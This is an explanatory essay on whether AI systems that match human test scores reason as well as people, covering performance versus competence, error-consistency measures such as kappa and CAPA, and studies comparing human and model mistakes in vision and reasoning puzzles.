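# Do AI Systems That Match Human Scores Reason as Well as Humans?

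## What would it mean to match human scores and still reason less well?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now equal or beat people on many tests of reasoning, but researchers disagree about what those scores show. A test samples only a small part of an ability, and two test-takers can get the same score in different ways. So a system could in principle match people's scores and still reason less well.

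Two students can each score 80 out of 100 on a mathematics exam even though one derives every answer from principles and the other recalls whichever of several hundred memorized solutions looks closest. A teacher could try to tell them apart by checking where each lost marks, or by setting problems unlike anything in the textbook. She could also ask each student to explain a step and then use the same idea in a new problem.

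A pupil can score well on tests while using wrong rules. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a twelve-year-old whose teacher considered him one of her best pupils. Benny's course required at least 80 percent on each test before a pupil moved on, and he progressed faster than most of his class. Yet he wrote 2/10 as 1.2, because he added the numerator and denominator and then put in a decimal point. By this rule 4/11 and 11/4 both came out as 1.5, which did not trouble him. To add or multiply decimals, he counted the decimal places in the question and put that many in the answer. This works for multiplication, so he correctly gave 3.2 for 8 × .4, but it fails for addition, and he gave .07 for .3 + .4. When he scored below 80 percent, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit. Erlwanger discovered all this,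 which the test scores had not revealed, by asking Benny to talk through his work.

### The basic terms

Most of the AI systems in this debate are language models. A language model is a neural network, which is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train it on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. By predicting one fragment after another, it can write an essay, a computer program or an answer to an exam question.

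A reasoning model is a language model given extra training to write out a long chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024), developers usually train the model first on selected examples of step-by-step work, then reward it for correct answers in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check them. The trace may or may not reflect the computation that produced the answer, even though it reads like a record of thought.

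A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems with each other or with people. Many benchmarks use questions from exams for humans, such as the Advanced Placement tests that American high-school students take.

A verifier is a procedure that reliably decides whether a candidate answer is right. For example, multiplying two proposed factors of a large number shows whether they are correct, however someone found them. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof written as code. People still have to confirm that the code proves the intended theorem. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the volunteers who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, described checking a 17-million-line proof. They used two independent tools to compare the proof's final theorem with Mathlib's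 statement of the hypothesis, and ran the proof through several separate checkers.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists' standard distinction between performance and competence describes what went wrong with Benny's tests. Performance is what someone does on a given test, and competence is the underlying ability the test is meant to measure. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the study of language, where it explains how a native speaker can blurt out "I swimmed yesterday" and still know the verb. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that anyone comparing people with machines needs it too.

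Competence usually means a kind of knowledge, and people disagree about whether machines know anything. Millière and Rathkopf avoid that dispute by defining competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions. This definition applies equally well to people and programs.

Performance can fall short of competence. Firestone gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, yet stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They expect things to fall but lack the motor control to act on that expectation. Similarly, a language model asked whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English may choose badly. It often does better when researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences, because answering the question takes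 an explicit judgment about grammar as well as a sensitivity to it. Unequal conditions can also produce a false gap. In one study, people beat language models at tracking agreement between subjects and verbs across nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. A reasoning model may also fail a problem when it is limited to a short intermediate text and solve the same problem when it is allowed a longer one.

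The opposite error is to credit a system with an ability because it passed a test. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise account of why exams work for people and might not work for models. It treats an interpretation of a concept as a function, *f*, that marks each relevant example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f\**. The interpretations people might hold form a limited set, F_h, because people misunderstand concepts in regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will make the same mistake with every haiku. An examiner can therefore pick a small "keystone" set of questions, S, such that anyone whose interpretation is in F_h and agrees with *f\** on all of S must hold *f\**.

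Let F_l be the set of interpretations that language models can have. If F_l equals F_h, the exam works for models too. If F_l contains an interpretation that agrees with *f\** on S but differs from it elsewhere, a model can pass the exam and still misunderstand the concept. This can happen even if the exam is well made, because its designers chose the questions to catch human mistakes.

To look for such cases, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were right 94.2 percent of the time. But when a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed about 40 percent of the tasks that involved producing or editing an example. Those models are now old, so the figure is only historical. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, makes a fair complaint about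 using definitions as the keystone: people too can state an idea without being able to apply it, though perhaps less often. That weakens the definition test more than the framework, since an examiner can always ask for more than a definition.

### Three meanings of "categorically less capable"

Calling AI reasoning categorically less capable means saying it is lesser in kind, whatever the scores. That can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

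Matching human scores while reasoning less well can mean reaching the answers by a different process from the human one. To show this, researchers have to examine more than the answers, for instance by asking solvers what rule they used. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind, using puzzles in which the solver works out how one colored grid turns into another. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, got 75.6 percent right when it received the grids as numbers, and people, who saw pictures, got 73 percent. But about 27 percent of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that missed the idea the puzzle was built around, compared with about 7 percent for people. The human figure is less certain because the researchers could not classify roughly 19 percent of the rules that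 people gave for correct answers.

Mistakes are another source of evidence. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), a study of people working on similar puzzles, found that wrong answers can reveal a solver's assumptions, which a count of right and wrong answers cannot. Researchers can also compute error consistency, which measures how much more often two reasoners both succeed or both fail on the same items than their accuracies predict.

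Even if an AI system reasons differently from people, it does not necessarily reason worse. Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that different means worse "mechanistic chauvinism" and answer it with an example from arithmetic. A network that learns a general method of addition unlike the one people use can still add, and it may add better than people do. A giant table of memorized sums would fail on any sum outside the table. The two methods differ in how far they extend, which does not depend on whether they resemble human thought. Beger and colleagues do not count o3's unintended rules as incorrect, and they accept that unhumanlike reasoning can be an advantage in some scientific work, such as finding new patterns in protein sequences. They worry that such rules may not carry over to new cases, and that people may not be able to follow them.

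The human side of the comparison also needs checking. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Buckner calls it "anthropofabulation" when we measure animals and machines against a flattering picture of human thought, in which people reason calmly from principles and never rely on context or association. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) challenge that picture in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*. They asked people simple questions about everyday events. Nearly everyone can say what happens to soup on a stove when Ali turns the stove on, but when the soup is on the table instead, people often fail to choose "colder". Carelessness does not seem to explain these errors, because participants in a second group tended to repeat their errors when asked the same question again, and would even defend them.

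A different and more damaging claim is that the ability fails outside the tested range. This does imply reasoning less well, because a method that covers fewer cases is weaker. Benny's decimal rule is an example. A high benchmark score cannot rule out such a failure. Mancoridis and colleagues note that 95 percent on a random sample of exam questions predicts about 95 percent on another sample of the same kind, but guarantees nothing about other uses of the same concepts. The evidence has to come from problems changed to include new wording, unfamiliar content or longer chains of steps. Song, Han and Goodman's survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) separates outright failure from performance that looks adequate but drops when problems are varied slightly. A single score conceals this second kind of failure.

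Even a clear drop in accuracy needs interpreting. Language models once did well on puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" and then did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took the drop as a sign that the models lacked a general grasp of analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a code tool, and that they might still grasp analogy. A good test would change one thing at a time and give people the same changes. A drop in accuracy counts against the model only where people's accuracy holds up, and the soup question shows that it sometimes doesn't.

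The strongest claim is that some ability is missing, such as the ability to form new concepts. Failure on one test is weak evidence for this. The evidence is much better if the failure persists after researchers have ruled out every other explanation they can think of. Firestone gives the example of Nim, a chimpanzee. Since chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for speech, researchers raised him among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which makes it much easier to believe that an ability is missing. Firestone's machine example is a family of image-recognition networks that could not learn to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. The finding applies only to those networks.

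It is hard to establish that an AI system lacks an ability, and one clear success would refute the claim. An ordinary benchmark cannot show that a system forms new concepts, because its answer key contains only what people already know. Better evidence would be a definition or construction that the system introduced itself and that then proved useful on problems it was not made for.

### Where the question stands in December 2026

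Much of this debate took shape when the best models were catching up with people, but on many reasoning tests they have since passed the human average. On Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday questions, people averaged 71 percent, GPT-5.2 scored 87 percent and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 percent. Yet those two models matched the pattern of human responses less closely than some weaker models did. The participants were ordinary volunteers, so beating their average is weak evidence of how a model compares with a careful expert.

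Mathematics is a much harder test, and AI has passed it with proofs in 2026 of theorems that human experts had failed to prove for decades or longer. The best known is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which says that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a function encoding the prime numbers lie on one line. The number theorist Levent Alpöge found the proof working with Anthropic's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that he released it as Lean code, without a conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later.

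Matching human scores is therefore often weaker evidence of machine reasoning now than solving problems that people could not. Recalling worked solutions, as a student might, is a poor explanation for a proof that no one had written down, although a system might still find one by recombining known methods on a scale no person could manage. Anyone who holds that such a system reasons less well than people has to explain how a narrower ability reached a result that people could not. The ability might work only where a verifier can reject the bad attempts, or the system might have searched through a vast number of existing ideas instead of forming new ones. Correct answers don't settle whether either explanation is true, because both concern how the system found them.

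## How can we tell whether two reasoners make the same mistakes?

A score of 80 out of 100 does not show which 20 items a reasoner missed. Two reasoners with that score might miss the same 20 items, or each might miss 20 that the other gets right. The second case suggests that they work in different ways.

Comparing errors item by item is an old idea in psychology. In the 1960s the hearing researcher David Green argued that researchers should try to predict how people respond to each stimulus, not only how often they are right on average. He expected accuracy to become a poor way to judge models of perception once the models were good enough. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, built on Green's idea when they proposed error consistency.

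### How error consistency works

Error consistency is written κ (the Greek letter kappa). Its formula comes from Jacob Cohen, who published it in 1960 as a measure of agreement between raters:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two reasoners agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. Observed agreement is the share of items on which they agree. Expected agreement is the share on which they would agree if they made their mistakes independently. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). We subtract expected agreement from observed agreement because accurate reasoners agree on most items whatever their methods. For example, two reasoners who are each right 95 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently will agree on about 90 percent of items.

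Suppose two reasoners each get 80 of 100 items right. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and κ depends on how many misses they share:

| Both miss | Both get right | Only one gets right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 12 | 72 | 16 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 64 | 32 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

We would expect these two reasoners to share 4 misses by chance, so κ is 0 if they share exactly 4. If they share none, κ is −0.25, the lowest value they can reach. κ can be −1 only if each reasoner is right on exactly half the items and each is right where the other is wrong.

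Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ for two equally accurate reasoners as the share of results the second would have to copy from the first to produce that much agreement. If the second reasoner in the example copied half its results and otherwise worked independently, agreement would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.84, which is the row where κ is 0.5.

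### Faults in the measure, and remedies

Error consistency does not depend on which wrong answer each reasoner gave. The 12 shared misses in the example count as agreement even if the two reasoners never gave the same wrong answer. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) describes two equally accurate systems, one that mistakes bears for cats and one that mistakes bears for books. Most people would find the first mistake easier to understand, but both count the same toward κ.

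Their remedy, misclassification agreement, uses only the items that both reasoners missed and applies Cohen's formula to the wrong answers they chose. Suppose they gave the same wrong answer on 8 of their 12 shared misses, and chance would have produced 4 matches. Misclassification agreement is then (8 − 4) / (12 − 4) = 0.5. This method discards most of the data, so it needs a test on which both reasoners make many mistakes.

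A different remedy uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible answer. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out that two models can assign almost identical probabilities and still choose different answers, for example if one puts 49 percent on option A and 51 percent on B, and the other does the reverse. They therefore define observed agreement as the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. For expected agreement, they assume two independent models that each put their average probability on the right answer and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. These two values go into the same formula as before, and the result is called CAPA. CAPA also distinguishes between different wrong answers, and it works for people if each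 person's chosen answer gets a probability of 1.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, so that updated or copied versions of one model would not distort the result. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may have changed since.

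If the trend has continued, agreement between two strong models is weaker confirmation than it seems. Goel and colleagues found a related problem when they asked models to grade other models' answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a smaller model from its own family as right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model as right 67 percent of the time. Yet the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51 percent to 41. Across nine judges, models whose errors resembled the judge's got higher marks, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. These comparisons are all between models, which could become more like each other without becoming more like people.

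Small samples are another problem, because a few items can change κ a lot. If the reasoners in the example had shared 14 misses instead of 12, κ would have been 0.625 instead of 0.5. Klein and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval. A computer can estimate one by drawing items from the test at random, with repeats, and recalculating κ thousands of times. In their simulations, with a true κ of 0.5, the 95 percent interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 items. They advise using at least 1,000. When they reanalyzed a well-known comparison of 52 vision models with people, the gap between models and people remained, but each model's interval overlapped with those of the models ranked next to it. Much of the published ranking of models by how human-like they are could therefore be noise.

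κ has less room to vary as one reasoner approaches a perfect score, and this is the fault that matters most for today's AI. Suppose one reasoner stays at 80 percent while the other improves to 95 percent, or 5 mistakes in 100 questions. Even if the first reasoner makes all 5 of those mistakes too, observed agreement is 0.85 and expected agreement is 0.77, so κ cannot exceed 0.35. If the second reasoner reaches 99 percent, the limit falls to 0.08. At 100 percent, κ is always 0, and if both reasoners are perfect, the formula divides by zero.

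The measure is therefore least informative for the strongest models. Klein and colleagues suggest choosing items hard enough that accuracy is around 75 percent, and never above 90, but this only works if the items are hard for the model and possible for people. If one reasoner gets everything wrong, κ is also 0. For example, people score zero by definition on a set of theorems that no human had proved, so we cannot use error consistency to compare people with the AI systems that proved those theorems.

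Even with good data, a κ of 0.4 between a model and a person means little until we know how well people agree with each other. People differ, and some of their mistakes are slips, so 1 is the wrong target. Agreement also depends on difficulty. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) grouped distorted images by how far the distortion lowered people's accuracy, then compared models with people within each group. On the most distorted images, people were guessing and their agreement with each other fell sharply, so a low κ for a model there would be no evidence of a difference. On moderately and strongly distorted images, no model agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other. The kinds of model that looked most human changed with difficulty, which an average over all the images would have hidden.

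### Results from vision

Researchers developed error consistency on images, where they can show people and models the same picture and distort it until both make mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen image-recognition networks with ten people who had seen each picture for a fifth of a second and chosen one of 16 categories, such as "car" or "dog". The pictures included line drawings, black silhouettes, and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On the line drawings and the mixed images, κ between networks and people was close to zero, while people agreed with each other well beyond chance. The networks agreed with one another even more than people did. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that human and machine vision probably use very different strategies.

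In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) argue that part of this result came from the method. In the line-drawing data they reanalyzed, the networks' accuracies were often far from people's, and κ fell as the gap widened. They show that an accuracy gap of *d* limits κ to (1 − *d*)² / (1 + *d*²), so κ can't exceed about 0.62 when accuracies differ by 20 points. They also found that the method for sorting the networks' 1,000 original categories into 16 made the networks heavily favor some categories. This shared bias makes networks fail on the same pictures, which inflates the agreement between them.

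Qian and colleagues instead compared activity inside the networks with recordings from the brains of two macaques. For each pair of categories, such as boats and cars, they measured how strongly each observer's activity favored one category over the other for each picture, then correlated those measurements across pictures. This avoids the problems with accuracy and bias. The correlation was 0.57 between the two monkeys and averaged 0.29 between a monkey and one of 43 networks. More accurate networks were less like the monkeys. The first figure is uncertain because it comes from only two monkeys, and the comparison didn't include people. Still, accounting for the critique seems to shrink the gap between brains and networks without removing it.

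In newer tests, models are often more accurate than people. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) covered images with shapes or stickers, broke them into mosaics, and distorted them in three other ways unlikely to appear in training data. Nineteen people classified the images in a laboratory, with an average accuracy of 47 percent. The best person scored 55 percent and the best model 67.5 percent. The paper's chart of error consistency between models and people gives a range of 0.15 to 0.45, but its main text gives 0 to 0.4.

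Unequal accuracy cannot fully explain values this low, because κ could still reach about 0.6 with scores of 47 and 67.5 percent. But the study has no human baseline, since only one person saw each image. Li and colleagues suspect that the models used cues that people ignore, such as bits of background still visible around a hidden object.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a model can share people's errors. Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on 80 of the silhouettes that the ten people in the earlier work had classified. The average κ between two people was 0.489. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.589 against the group and GPT-5.4 scored 0.536, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Pro were also just above the human average. None of these models matched the most typical person, who scored 0.616 against the other nine.

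The four models are exceptions, although these results seem to contradict the paper's title. Accuracy above the human level did not guarantee human-like errors. Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than people, and 30 of those had a κ below that of the average human pair. Claude Opus 4.8 got one more silhouette right than Opus 4.6, but its κ was only 0.389. The title would still be misleading as a general law, because across all 45 models the more accurate ones tended to have a slightly higher κ.

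With only 80 images, some of the differences between models are probably noise. The resemblance also did not carry over to other tasks. When Opus 4.6 was asked which of three objects was the odd one out, it matched people's usual choice 40 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for always picking the same position.

### What shared errors can show about a shared process

Geirhos and colleagues treat shared errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. Their example is two standard computer programs for sorting a list, quicksort and mergesort. Quicksort picks an item and separates the rest into smaller and larger ones, then repeats this within each part. Mergesort sorts small pieces and combines them. Both programs always produce the same output, so comparing their answers could not tell them apart.

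Reasoners can also make the same mistakes because some items are hard for everyone or badly written. Athreya and Malladi show that their version of κ rises and falls with the covariance between a model's success on each item and the share of people who get that item right. A high κ means that the model tends to fail on the items that more people get wrong. A badly smudged photograph, for example, is hard for any viewer, however that viewer works. Xu and Bikakis's group note that students who choose the same wrong option may share a misunderstanding, or the question may be ambiguous.

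Giving the same wrong answers is better evidence of a shared mistake than getting the same questions wrong. Benny, a boy who had invented his own rules for fractions, converted both 4/11 and 11/4 to 1.5. Another pupil could get both wrong for many reasons, but one who also wrote 1.5 for both would very probably be using Benny's rule. The evidence is strongest when researchers state the suspected rule first, work out which unusual answers it would produce, and then look for them. They can test language models this way, using reasoning problems on which people's typical mistakes are well known.

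A low κ can also have more than one explanation. Some pairs of people in the silhouette data had a κ as low as 0.15, and few would conclude that they see in fundamentally different ways. Two reasoners may also have a low κ because they receive different information. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the images they gave to a vision model without changing the model. Its κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with an average of 0.43 between people. They argue that the blur imitates the loss of fine detail when people see a picture for only a fifth of a second. The blur also lowered the model's accuracy from 78 to 72 percent, the same as people's, which makes a higher κ possible. Under either explanation, much of the original gap did not come from how the model processed the images.

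Even when a low κ reflects a different process, it does not show which process is better. A model that uses the background to recognize a hidden boat gets some pictures right that people get wrong, which lowers its κ. But if it relies on the water around the boat, it may fail when the boat is on a trailer. To find out, researchers would have to change the background and test the model again.

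## Do language models make the mistakes people make?

People make some reasoning mistakes so regularly that psychologists can predict them. The best-known example is from a puzzle Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, F, 3 and 7. The solver has to say which cards to turn over to check the rule that every card with a D has a 3 on its other side. The answer is D and 7, because the rule is false only if some card pairs a D with a number other than 3. The 3 doesn't need checking, since the rule allows any letter on its back. Most people choose D, but they are much more likely to add the 3 than the 7.

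The puzzle gets easier when the rule is familiar. Suppose each card stands for a person, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Many more people now correctly choose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic has not changed. Psychologists call this a content effect, a change in accuracy that comes from what a problem is about. In one study, even academic mathematicians got the abstract version right less than half the time.

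Critics have often treated content effects, in which a problem's subject matter influences how people or models judge its logic, as a sign that language models do not really reason. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave people and models of the time, including GPT-3.5, newly written logic problems, some of which asked whether an argument was valid. People often accept that if all students read, and some readers write essays, then some students must write essays. They are much less likely to accept that if all students read, and some readers are professors, then some students must be professors. Both arguments are invalid for the same reason. The models showed the same bias toward believable conclusions. Even among problems of the same type, those that people found harder tended to be harder for the models.

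Results on the card puzzle were more mixed. Realistic rules helped people and most of the models, but the larger models were more accurate than people and made different mistakes. Later studies have also found both similarities and differences between models and people.

### Everyday causes and effects

Studdiford and Lupyan looked for content effects in situations that need no training in logic. They wrote 433 short questions about everyday events, each with two possible answers, and compared the responses of 142 people and 46 models. When told that the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, people often fail to say that the soup gets colder. But when the question states that the soup got colder and asks where it was, most people correctly choose the table. They seem to have the knowledge they need but use it only when the question is asked in a certain way.

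Changing a single word can change people's answers just as much. When asked about coffee on the table, 79 percent of people said it would get colder, but less than 1 percent said this about stew. People were also twice as likely to think the table would get wet when the empty container knocked over was a teapot rather than a jar.

Carelessness explains only part of this. One group saw its missed questions a second time; the paper gives the group's size as 70 in one place and 49 in another. In that group, getting a question wrong the first time made the odds of getting it wrong again about 3.8 times as high. But people's first and second scores were only moderately correlated, at 0.60, so some of the errors were probably slips.

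Ambiguity may explain some of the others. When someone mentions that Ali turned on the stove, a listener assumes that the stove has something to do with the stew. If more than 99 percent of people give the same "wrong" answer, they may be answering a slightly different question than the researchers intended. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that their questions are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked only for the more likely answer. The human average of 71 percent may therefore understate how well people reason about kitchen situations. It would still be notable if models read the questions the way people do.

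Some models made mistakes on the same kinds of questions as people. The closest match was Gemma-4-12b, a small model from Google. Across 22 groups of questions, Gemma's confidence in the right answers had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. For example, both Gemma and people did better on questions about the direction of distant cities than on those about the direction of nearby paintings. Gemma resembled people in this way even though it answered only 61 percent of the questions correctly.

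The figure of 0.89 overstates the resemblance because it comes from the best-fitting of 46 models and is based on averages over whole groups of questions, which hide disagreements about single questions. In a further set of questions that differed only in an irrelevant word, such as coffee or stew, Gemma's correlation with people was 0.40.

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, which both beat the human average, avoided mistakes that people often make, so they resembled people less. As with κ, this is partly because a model that makes few mistakes has few to share with people. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning traces for the questions that people more often got wrong, even after Studdiford and Lupyan accounted for the type of question. Many of the questions that were hard for people seem to have been hard for DeepSeek-R1 too, although it got most of them right.

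### What produces the resemblance inside the models

Studdiford and Lupyan also looked inside the models, focusing on attention heads (which the paper sometimes calls neurons). These small components carry information from one word in a text to another. The researchers wanted to find out whether the human-like pattern came from heads that respond to a question's structure or from those that respond to its subject matter.

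If a question begins with a painting to the north of Ali, changing "north" to "south" changes the right answer, but changing "painting" to "mountain" does not. The researchers ran a model on the original question but replaced one head's activity with its activity on an altered version, then measured how much the model's answer changed. A head was content-sensitive if changing "painting" to "mountain" had the larger effect, and abstraction-sensitive if changing "north" to "south" did.

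They then switched off the most content-sensitive heads, a few at a time, and the match with people quickly got worse. Switching off the abstraction-sensitive heads harmed the match less than switching off heads chosen at random. The pattern held across the 15 models they analyzed this way. So these models do represent abstract relations such as "north of", but their resemblance to people depends mostly on something else.

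This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the model and watched the result. But switching off content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more than switching off other heads, so general damage to the model may explain some of the lost resemblance. The researchers also couldn't run the experiment on GPT-5.2, whose internal activity is not public, and nobody can run it on people. Studdiford and Lupyan infer that people also rely heavily on pattern matching from people's behavior and its similarity to the models' behavior.

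Even if that conclusion is wrong, a content effect alone can't show that a model reasons worse than people, because most people answer correctly about coffee and wrongly about stew.

### Fallacies that a theory predicts

A theory that predicts people's wrong answers allows a stricter test. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the erotetic theory of reasoning ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"), which the philosopher Philipp Koralus developed with Salvador Mascarenhas. According to the theory, people treat a statement with several alternatives as a question and the next thing they learn as its answer.

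Suppose we know two things about a card game:

- Either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.

About 60 percent of people say it follows that Mary has an ace. But Sally could have a king, John a queen and someone else a jack, in which case Mary might not have an ace.

The theory explains the mistake in three steps:

1. The first statement leaves two alternatives open, one with Mary's ace and a king, the other with John's queen and a jack.
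2. The reasoner takes "Sally has a king" as the answer to which alternative is true, and looks for the one that has most in common with it. Only the first alternative mentions a king.
3. The reasoner drops the second alternative. What remains includes Mary's ace.

This shortcut saves effort and often works. When it leads to a mistake, people can correct it by asking a further question, such as whether John might have a queen anyway. Koralus proved that reasoners who ask enough of these questions reach logically correct conclusions.

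The theory also implies that the order of the premises matters. If we first learn that Sally has a king, we have only one possibility in mind and nothing to drop. When we then read the either-or statement, we keep both of its alternatives and avoid the fallacy. The order makes no difference in logic, but in experiments it has affected people's reasoning.

Richardson and colleagues used software to generate 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy. They placed the problems in invented settings, such as an alchemist's laboratory, so that real-world knowledge would not help. They then asked 38 models what, if anything, followed. Another language model translated each answer into logical notation, and a program checked whether it was correct and, if not, whether it was the predicted fallacy.

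The researchers measured general capability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Accuracy on these problems averaged 41 percent and had almost no relation to capability. But the share of wrong answers that were predicted fallacies tended to rise with capability. The rank correlation (ρ) was 0.36, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of the models were identical.

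An earlier study, *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus, 2023), had reached a similar conclusion. On a set of classic problems that included Wason's cards, human-like fallacies rose from 18 percent of GPT-3's answers to 34 percent of GPT-4's. Koralus's explanation is that the same habits of thought produce both people's successes and their fallacies. A model could therefore learn the bad inferences from text that consists mostly of good ones.

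The newer result is suggestive but limited. A correlation of 0.36 leaves most of the variation between models unexplained. The researchers also found no significant rise in fallacies as a share of all answers, only as a share of wrong ones. They did not give the 383 problems to people, so "human-like" here means "what the theory predicts of humans". The theory has done well on other problems, but nobody knows how well it predicts people's answers to these.

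The flat accuracy is also weak evidence about current AI. The newest of the 38 models date from early 2025, and the reasoning models among them had only 2,400 tokens, or word fragments, for thinking. The published sample prompts even told models to answer immediately. According to the theory, hurried reasoners are the ones who should commit fallacies.

Reversing the order of the premises turned between 20 and 88 percent of the fallacies into correct answers, depending on the model, and the change was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. Premise order also affects people, but the theory may not explain all of the effect. In the paper's example, a small Google model called Gemma 2 was told that either reality warping is matter-moving or precognition is space-bending, and then that reality warping either is or is not matter-moving. The second statement adds no information, but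 the model wrongly concluded that reality warping is matter-moving. When given a problem of the same form with the empty statement first, it correctly drew no conclusion.

Yet by the theory's matching rule, the fallacy should occur in either order here. Claude 3.7 Sonnet committed it with the empty statement first, and Richardson and colleagues list that answer as a predicted fallacy. Gemma's improvement shows that it was sensitive to order, or perhaps to the change of setting from psychic powers to engineered organisms, but not that it was dropping alternatives as the theory describes.

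### Rebuilding wrong answers as programs

A grid puzzle can have thousands of wrong answers, while a yes-or-no question has only one. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of colored-grid puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few examples and draws the answer for a new grid. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, tried to recover the rules behind wrong answers, using responses from more than 1,700 people.

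In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except one, which turns red. The right rule is to make the least common shape red. The most common wrong answer makes the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two of the three examples but not the third.

To find rules like this automatically, LeGris and colleagues began with a short computer program that solves the puzzle correctly. They showed a language model this program and someone's wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program produced that answer. They ran every altered program and kept only those whose output matched the person's answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells in larger grids. For the puzzle above, the successful change replaces the step that picks the least common shape with one that picks the rightmost. The researchers could then run the new program on the puzzle's examples to see which ones the mistaken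 rule explains.

After the researchers set aside near-misses and copied grids, the method accounted for 49 percent of people's remaining wrong answers. Where the researchers compared it with trying every possible one-line change, it explained about twice as many wrong answers as that approach did.

The mistaken programs were simpler than the correct ones, averaging 19 percent shorter on the puzzles with human-written solutions. The method itself explains only some of this difference, since it shortened programs by 5 percent when the researchers used correct answers instead of wrong ones. The most common type of mistake, at 45 percent, was applying the right operation using the wrong feature, such as choosing a shape by its position instead of its rarity.

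About a fifth of the mistaken programs fitted some of the examples but not all. These often fitted the first example or the first few, as if people had found a rule early on and stopped checking. LeGris and colleagues see this as satisficing, settling for an answer that seems good enough. They also offer a more mundane explanation, that puzzle designers tend to put the simplest examples first, so a rule that misses a later complication will still fit the early ones.

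A bigger problem for the satisficing account is that more than three-quarters of the programs fitted none of the examples, and people are unlikely to settle for a rule that explains nothing they have seen. They may have found a good rule and applied it badly, or the program may not be the rule they used. Two different programs could typically reproduce the same wrong answer, so a match does not prove that the person used either one.

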